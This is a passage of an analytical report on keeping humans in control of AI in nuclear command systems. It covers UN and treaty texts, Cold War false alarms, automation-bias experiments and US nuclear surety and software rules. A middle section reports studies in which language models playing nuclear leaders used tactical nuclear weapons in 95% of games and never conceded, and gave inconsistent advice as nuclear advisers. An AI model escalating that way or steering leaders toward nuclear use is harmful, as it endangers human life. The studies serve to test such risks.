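The operative paragraphs go further than either formula. In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. In paragraph 2, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control. It also urges them to affirm that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states about their "implementation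 mechanisms", without prejudice to national security. This is the closest any text in the table comes to requesting technical rules, though each state would decide what its rules contained.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

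Most of these governments had already accepted some version of human control, so the principle was probably not the obstacle. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also opposed that resolution. The other five nuclear-armed states neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text.

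The United States objected in large part to the forum. Explaining its vote on the general resolution, it said the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". That objection would apply to the nuclear resolution even if Washington agreed with its wording. Russia dislikes undefined terms, so it would also have reason to object to the nuclear resolution's demand for "human control and oversight", which the text does not define.

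The positions of Britain and France on the resolution are harder to explain. Its repeated references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons don't seem to be the reason. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement on that year's nuclear resolutions, the two countries and the United States said they shared the "ultimate goal" of a world without nuclear weapons and called the NPT the foundation for reaching it.

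The scope of paragraph 1 is a more likely obstacle. Under the 2022 formula, the British government could argue that moving messages from a jammed satellite to a radio link is not critical to any decision. Paragraph 1 would still require human control and oversight of a program that does this, because the program is part of a communications system. Governments that keep these arrangements secret may also have disliked the request to publish policies and report on mechanisms. Both explanations are inferences from the text and the votes.

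*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on the draft or parts of it. The Assembly voted separately on paragraph 4, which only puts the subject on the following year's agenda. Eight states voted against that paragraph and 44 abstained.

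States without nuclear weapons had criticisms too. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records Egypt's regret that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations while the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Japan, an American ally, abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text neglected what is specific to human control in the nuclear field and did not set out concretely how follow-up should proceed. It also thought a preambular paragraph on malfunction and intrusion confused general digital risks with risks specific to AI.

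The vote is consistent with the case for deliberate vagueness, since the resolution covers more than the Lima statement and no nuclear-armed state supported it. But Mexico had already softened the text without winning any of them over. If the forum itself was the obstacle, at least for Washington, further redrafting would not have helped.

An abstention did not necessarily mean rejection. India made its Geneva statement about two months after abstaining, and *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds in both texts the same basic conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

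### What happened at the UN and the NPT in 2026

RSIS considers resolution 80/23 a key platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved and describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The General Assembly's autumn 2026 session was the first chance to see which assessment was right, because paragraph 4 of the resolution had placed the subject on its provisional agenda. No follow-up resolution is known as of early December 2026, but states may still have tabled one, since the 2025 text did not reach its final vote until 1 December.

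The NPT review conference, held earlier in 2026, is a forum the Western nuclear powers prefer, and it works by consensus, so no majority can outvote them. An opinion article in InDepthNews reports that early drafts of the final document contained language on AI in nuclear command, that only Russia opposed it, and that a later draft dropped it. If this is correct, the United States, Britain and France, like China, were willing to accept some multilateral wording on the subject. That would support the view that their difficulty with resolution 80/23 was with its terms or its forum.

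The deletion made no difference to the outcome. The delegates could not agree on any final document, for the third review conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The 2022 conference was one of those failures, so that year's working paper is still only a statement by its three authors.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

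Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions made with AI. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report of 20 November, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). The US broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

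Without a text, the exact wording is uncertain. The Reuters headline says military AI decisions "should" involve humans, while VOA's account says humans "must always be involved". Neither version mentions nuclear weapons. The reported agreement is broader than the one in Lima because it concerns military decisions in general. It is also weaker, because being involved in a decision requires less than controlling it, and an officer who presses "confirm" on a machine's recommendation would count as involved.

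The agreement may well be real, since Bessent is a senior official and Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails on AI were good. But China can't be held to a spoken summary by the American side. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Bessent's account contains no such limits. Until Beijing confirms the agreement or someone publishes a text, the Lima sentence remains the only written one on the subject that the two countries share.

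Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the three "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no date. The article describes other clauses, on subjects from UN reform to fuel supplies, but none on AI. It may have left out a minor clause, but the first joint commitment on AI by the three largest nuclear powers would probably have been noticed. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

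### The nuclear ban treaty conference

The latest text comes from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which have renounced nuclear weapons. They held the treaty's first review conference in New York from late November to 4 December 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning, given at a forum on the treaty shortly before the conference opened, that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

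The parties' declaration warned that AI in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The parties also called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. No other wording quoted here mentions early warning, though the 2022 wording covers it by implication. The report paraphrases the call for human control, at one point as control over the weapons themselves, so it is less certain that the call covers all the systems listed in the warning.

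The parties to the ban treaty called for both human control and disarmament in the same declaration, saying it was "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately. Pairing the two calls can keep support for human control from seeming to legitimise nuclear use. This allowed opponents of nuclear weapons to support human control, but it also tied their call to a demand that no nuclear-armed state currently accepts.

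## Which uses of AI leave a human in control

The table shows whether five possible arrangements would satisfy the narrow wording from Lima ("the decision to use nuclear weapons") and the broad wording of 2022 ("informing and executing" such decisions). The verdicts are this report's interpretation of the wording, because no government appears to have published how it would judge such cases.

| Arrangement | Narrow wording: "the decision to use" | Broad wording: "informing and executing" |
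|---|---|---|
| AI classifies a sensor signal as an attack | Compatible, since a leader still decides | Compatible only if a person can check and overrule the classification |
| AI decides which alerts reach leaders | Compatible on a literal reading | Incompatible if nobody reviews what the program holds back |
| AI ranks response options and shows one as recommended | Compatible | Unclear: an officer may control the list or merely pass it on |
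| AI transmits an order after a human gives it | Compatible | Compatible if people supervise the transmission and can stop it |
| A human authorises launch in advance if stated conditions are met | Disputed: a human set the conditions, but a machine may judge whether they hold | Incompatible if no person confirms the conditions and releases the order |

### Before the leader decides

If a program classifies a satellite signal as an attack, the decision on how to respond formally remains the leader's, so the narrow wording would allow the program to do this with no officer watching. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says it is unclear whether "the loop" in such commitments includes the assessment of early-warning data. The broad wording does cover that assessment, so a person must be able to overrule the program. To do so sensibly, the person needs more information than the program's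 classification.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the daily chance of a real attack in calm times is one in a million, then over ten million days there would be about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in a thousand, about 99% of alarms would be genuine. How much an officer should trust an alarm therefore depends on the political situation, which the sensor does not measure.

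A program that decides which alerts reach leaders can pass on a false alarm or hold back a true one. If it holds back a true one, leaders never face a decision, so a promise about who controls that decision doesn't apply. Some filtering is unavoidable, but a learned model has no written criteria for discarding alerts, so officers may not know what it tends to miss. If they can open the discarded alerts and regularly inspect a sample, the arrangement comes much closer to meeting the broad wording.

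The STRATCOM commander already gives the president a recommendation. The president can ask the commander to explain it, and the commander is answerable for it. If a program ranks the options first, the broad wording is still satisfied when the commander examines the list and can rewrite it. It is hard to say the wording is satisfied when the commander only reads the list aloud, though an organisation chart would not show the difference. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers AI less suited to recommending courses of action than to optimisation, where people can measure the result objectively. Labelling an option "recommended" can also make it harder to reject, because a president who wants to choose something else needs a reason and, with seven minutes to decide, may not have time to find one.

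### Orders sent by machine and orders given in advance

Machines have always carried launch orders, by cable or radio, and nobody considers that a loss of human control. AI would change little if it only chose the route. Crews check the order against codes they already hold, so a program without access to those codes could not forge one. It could still delay an order, send it to the wrong units, or deliver one the president had since cancelled. If the program also drafted the order, as the war room does now, an error in the target or the time would go out with valid codes. The narrow wording does not address these failures because the decision has already been made. The broad wording would require people to supervise the transmission and be able to stop it.

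Advance authorisation is the hardest case. A historical example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the early 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

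According to these accounts, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, which gave a provisional authorisation. The system then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority passed to a small duty crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided against it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but its present design is secret. This evidence does not support popular descriptions of Perimeter as a machine that fires by itself.

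Perimeter, as described, used fixed conditions and needed no AI. With a crew, it arguably satisfies the narrow wording, since leaders authorise a launch and officers carry it out. But the crew would know very little. They would act because they could not reach anyone, and their main evidence of an attack would be that the system had given them authority to launch.

The narrow wording would be much harder to apply to the version without a crew. Establishing the facts may be the hardest part of a nuclear decision, as the false alarms of the Cold War showed, and this version would leave that part to a machine. A defender could still argue that a human had decided to use nuclear weapons if the conditions were met. The Lima sentence leaves unclear when the human must decide, and whether a decision made days before the facts are known still counts.

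Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to gain time. A leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If Yarynich was right, a system that weakens human control over a retaliatory launch could make a mistaken launch less likely. This depends on the sensors and the communications check not failing together, for example in a large earthquake or a cyberattack.

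### Three alarms that people rejected

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. A training tape had got into an operational computer. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers had checked directly with the warning satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles.

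*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that the tape would probably have fooled an AI fed by the same computer. An AI with its own connection to each radar site might have noticed that the sites were reporting nothing, so how engineers connect an AI may matter as much as how intelligent it is.

In June 1980, false warnings of a missile attack appeared twice in one week. Screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and did not match between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, in NORAD's communications equipment, which put the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles. NORAD's own screens and sensors showed no attack. Detection had worked correctly, and the fault lay in the communications between the warning centre and the people it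 informed. A rule that covered only the classification of signals would not have applied to this fault.

The alarm on 26 September 1983 was a classification error. Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, but his report would have informed those who did. Petrov later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhausts.

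In all three years, people could check the alarm against something that did not depend on the failed component. In 1979 and 1980, they could check it against the sensors themselves. In 1983, Petrov could rely on his knowledge of how a war would probably start, and he also had reason to distrust the system. He said afterwards that he had not been certain. An officer whose system had worked flawlessly for ten years might have passed the alarm on.

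We cannot tell from these cases how reliably people catch errors. Payne (2026) argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that the norm against nuclear use may look stronger than it is because we can observe only crises that ended without such use. Human judgment about false alarms may look more reliable than it is for the same reason. Three correct rejections are encouraging, but they are consistent with a human failure rate of either one in five or one in a thousand.

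### How people treat a machine's advice

Experiments can measure how far people defer to AI, which a few historical cases cannot do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

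Participants judged from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to decide and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly determined whether its advice was right. In control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

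Participants changed 23% of the answers they were free to change. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge of AI, exposure to it and experience using it, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and believe they understand it, but do not recognise its limits. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

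Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the AI, and only indirectly how often it misled them. The task was also very different from a nuclear decision. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, and the same may be partly true for warning crews. The results are harder to extend to a president, although a leader who uses chatbots but has never studied how they fail could well be near the curve's peak.

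Trained people may be less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether that adviser was a human or an AI.

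This is the best evidence here that a person in the loop can be a real safeguard, but it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets knew more about AI, most were studying science or engineering, and the researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. Those are the errors to expect from a program that filters alerts for leaders.

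Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they take as a sign of excessive distrust. But the 45% seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch. The paper describes the figure as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer, yet it counts 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be only 1,560 trials of any kind.

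Having people in the loop does not always prevent deadly errors, because people may distrust a correct machine or trust a faulty one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. People were in the loop, but the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

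### Language models as players and as advisers

Payne's study of language models in nuclear crises drew attention in early 2026 because the models used nuclear weapons so readily. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

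Both sides moved at the same time in every turn. Each announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. The simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was unintended.

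At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three actions reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

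Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain some of the difference. This is still probably the most useful result for nuclear command, because a model could look cautious in a test without time pressure, but the launch decision it might support would have to be made within minutes.

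In these simulations, the models made the decisions themselves, with no president who could ignore a suggestion and no adviser who could object to it. The games had winners and losers, and the models received leadership profiles to act out, one of which was tolerant of risk. The 95% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a government would be to use nuclear weapons if its officials consulted such a model. Payne himself writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

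*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of AI that ranks options. The researchers asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action to a named state. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

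The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between states may be strategically appropriate. Their study can't determine whether they are, because its questions have no correct answers.

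Inconsistency may be the bigger problem for a leader reading a screen. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and a president who sees a single option marked "recommended" cannot tell whether the program would have marked a different one on a second try. Engineers could reduce some of this variation by turning down a setting that deliberately adds randomness to a model's output. The answers would then be more consistent but no more correct, and the leader would lose a sign that the question was close.

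Neither study included a human decision-maker. The aircraft experiments had human participants, but those participants had a much simpler question to answer. A combined experiment would put experienced officials in the leader's role and give them a model adviser that was sometimes wrong. It would provide more evidence about human control than any of these studies does alone.

### Does the pledge create false confidence?

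Critics of the human-control pledge mostly agree with it but worry about what it leaves out. Writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argued that the consensus on launch decisions overshadows the harder problem that AI used at earlier stages may give leaders false confidence in the information they base those decisions on.

Shanahan's argument depends on the systems outside NC3. Militaries are adding AI to intelligence analysis, surveillance and conventional weapons, where a pledge about nuclear weapons does not obviously apply. The results feed into broader assessments, some of which reach the people who prepare nuclear options. By then, nobody may remember that a language model wrote part of the summary. If models depend on each other's output, a small early error can grow. In a crisis, there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the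 intelligence. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least let a leader ask about its influence.

The broad wording partly closes this gap, because "informing" covers a lot, but it doesn't cover every route to nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If those satellites also supported the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. This could happen even if neither side used AI in nuclear command and both governments kept their commitments. AI that helped to find submarines or mobile missile launchers could also raise the risk of nuclear war, because a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike early.

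*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch, because errors can spread undetected whether or not a human is in the loop. Operators may trust the system too much, or distrust it and hesitate when speed is critical. The article proposes setting a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch and focusing on that rather than on whether a human is present.

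The false alarms and the Patriot accidents make it hard to dispute that a human can be formally in control and still be badly misled. There is less evidence that the pledge itself makes governments complacent. Nobody seems to have measured this, and there is at least one example against it. The same War on the Rocks article quotes General Cotton calling for research into cascading effects and the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions, even though the United States had already adopted its pledge on human control.

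The pledge's defenders can also reply that it excludes the worst design. Shanahan himself lists automated launch authority among the gravest risks of AI and calls these risks "relatively easy to proscribe". Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, and the temptation could return, which weakens the critics' answer that a ban on something nobody wants achieves little. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might find this attractive. Its officials and rivals could then cite the pledge when objecting to such a system.

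Another reply is that AI could improve the information. An officer in 1983 would have benefited from software trained to recognise sunlight on clouds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, which would leave more time for the decision, although it adds that AI might also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances. It also describes ways AI could strengthen human control directly, for example by continuously screening people with access to nuclear weapons and verifying their identity. How much this helps depends on a country's forces. A state without vulnerable silo-based missiles has less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm is less dangerous and extra time is less valuable.

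Better warning might reduce the danger by less than it reduces false alarms, because the danger also depends on how often people believe a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the present system produces one false alarm a year and people accept one in a hundred, or one per century. If AI cut false alarms to one every ten years, but people came to trust the system so much that they accepted one in five, they would accept two per century. It is plausible that people would accept a larger share of false alarms from a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The size of this effect for nuclear warning crews is unknown. Training and regular exercises with planted errors might keep the acceptance rate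 low, and the West Point results give some reason to hope so.

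## How older nuclear principles became engineering rules

The United States has already turned one short nuclear principle, the always/never rule, into requirements that engineers can test. Under this rule, which combines what Hays calls positive and negative control, nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. The rule does not specify any system or threshold, so on its own it is as vague as the pledge of human control. Since about 1960, officials and engineers have added standards, design criteria and tests that show what it requires.

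A code lock that keeps a thief from using a nuclear weapon can also stop an authorised crew if they never receive the code. *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order from the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, requires protection against both deliberate unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use".

### Presidential control and coded locks

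Presidential control began as an instruction to people. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote that nobody was to drop the next atomic bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. The present version is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which makes the president the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. (*Nuclear surety* is the US military term for the safety, security and control of these weapons.)

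Such an instruction works only if people obey it. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found nuclear-armed allied fighters on alert, with little more than an American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off.

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. These locks, called *permissive action links*, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that a higher authority holds. Early models were simple electromechanical devices, while later ones took longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries.

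Engineers can test a lock in ways that nobody can test a person's obedience. Suppose a lock has a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong guesses. A thief guessing at random has a 10 in 1,000,000 chance, or 1 in 100,000, of guessing the code. If that is too high, the government can ask for a longer code.

Hardware alone was not enough, though. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks would have passed an equipment inspection while providing almost no protection, and only a check of how people chose the codes would have revealed the problem.

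### Two people for every task

The two-person rule addresses the threat from insiders who already have access. A U.S. Air Force instruction defined "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task so that nobody could tamper with a weapon alone. Each team member also needed a certificate of personal reliability. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that instruction.

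*DOD Instruction 5210.42* (2017) extends reliability checks beyond the weapons to people with specified duties in nuclear command and control. The 2024 surety instruction also bars people cleared for Sigma 14, a category of secrets that covers ways to defeat a weapon's protections, from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon.

Engineers then built the rule into the equipment. Design criteria for land-based missiles, reworded in a memorandum by the Department of the Air Force (2023), require the system to make it impossible for any one operator to transmit the authorisation and launch command. An inspector can test this by trying to send the command from one console.

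The two-person rule protects against a bad act by one person, but less well against a false belief that both people share. The same faulty screen may mislead two honest, reliable officers.

### Four standards

Between the always/never rule and the individual requirements are four surety standards. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024), a press release, they had not changed in substance since 1960. The Pentagon reworded them in December 2024. They now call for "positive measures", which can be design features, procedures or guards, to prevent:

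1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that is in an accident or that an aircrew jettisons
2. deliberate arming, launch or release, except under emergency war orders or on the direction of a competent authority
3. inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

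The last of the four standards previously required only "adequate security". The new wording covers cyberattacks and names the outcomes to prevent, but none of the four can be tested as written. For example, someone still has to decide how unlikely an accidental explosion must be.

### One in a billion

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for new weapons. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation was not to exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions. If 10,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would detonate prematurely in normal conditions during their lifetimes would be about one in 100,000.

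People often quote these figures without saying that they cover only malfunctions inside the bomb or warhead when it receives no arming or firing signals from outside. The figures therefore exclude a launch by someone with the right codes and a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. A related limit applies when the conventional explosive that sets off a nuclear weapon detonates at a single point, as it might if a bullet hits it. In that case, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

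Nobody can confirm such figures by testing whole weapons. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is roughly e^(−*np*). For that to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*. Confirming the one-in-a-million limit with 95% confidence would therefore take about three million accidents without a detonation, and confirming the one-in-a-billion limit would take about three billion weapon lifetimes without one.

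So engineers argue from the design instead. In the early 1970s Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical parts of American warheads, developed an approach with three main elements:

- A barrier isolates the parts that fire the weapon from stray electricity.
- Two switches called *strong links* control the only way through the barrier. They should stay open in a crash or fire, and they close only on receiving a special pattern of pulses, the *unique signal*, that a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate.
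- A *weak link*, which the weapon needs in order to detonate, fails early in a fire, before the strong links can give way.

Engineers can test strong links by the hundred, burning them, crushing them and subjecting them to electric shocks, which they cannot do with whole bombs. Suppose they find that each link has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given accident. If the failures are independent, both links fail in one accident in a million, which meets the limit. But if one in a hundred of a link's failures has a cause that also defeats the other link, the chance that both fail is about 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit.

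A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. One nearly led to disaster in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up pulled the arming pins from one of its hydrogen bombs and defeated most of the safeguards, so the bomb went through most of its arming sequence as if the crew had released it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

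The one-in-a-million figure is thus inferred from component tests, physics and an assumption of independence. It is still useful because critics can challenge particular steps in the inference and engineers can strengthen them.

### Rules for software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies the surety standards to code. The manual focuses on *critical signals*, the messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. It follows nearly every requirement with a sentence on what verification must prove.

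Several requirements define the human role far more exactly than any leaders' statement. The software may issue the final, irreversible signal to launch or release a weapon only after two distinct human affirmations that an operator cannot give by accident. One human action must be enough to cancel. Messages that make the weapon safe take priority over all others. Designers should also avoid a system that readies a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch, which amounts to having a human on the loop.

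The manual also specifies exactly when the human is no longer needed. If the crew has already prearmed the weapon and entered the authorisation, the software may send the final signal automatically. A vague promise of human control would not settle whether this is acceptable.

Other requirements support the strong links. The software must not store the unique signal in a directly usable form, may assemble it only as a result of an operator's action, and must overwrite it after sending it. The bit patterns for any two valid commands must differ in at least three places, so that two flipped bits cannot turn one command into another.

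The table follows one requirement down from the principle.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | Weapons must never work without an order |
| Surety standard | Positive measures must prevent inadvertent launch or release |
| Software requirement | The final signal needs two distinct human affirmations |
| Test | Verifiers must prove that the software withholds the signal until it has both |
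| Independent check | People outside the developer's organisation must examine the code |

For software that can start or alter a critical signal, that check is a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The checkers must be independent of the developers in management, finances and technical work, and may not belong to the same company. A checker who leaves must wait at least three years before joining the development team. The checkers write their own tests and do not share them with the developers. They look for sabotage as well as mistakes, and report any apparent sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center. At the end they should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered.

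This is expensive, and exceptions are possible. A program office that cannot meet a requirement must apply for a deviation, which gives the Safety Center a record of who accepted which risk.

### Which versions are in force

The documents in this chain do not all match yet. The new wording of the four standards takes effect only after the Pentagon and the armed services revise the rules that implement them, and until then the existing rules apply. The latest public version of the Department of Defense (2014) manual that applies the standards dates from May 2021. The Air Force renewed its top-level policy, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), in January 2026, but its public manuals on weapon design and software still print the old standards. The missile memorandum was due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force wrote its changes into the manual.

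The software manual was last amended in August 2022, and that text was still on the Air Force's website in July 2026. More than 80 safety experts met in June 2025 to rewrite it (Catanach 2025, *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*). *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* (Segura) reports that the revision was partly meant to keep up with emerging technology and that the Air Force expected to publish it later that year. No new text appears to be public.

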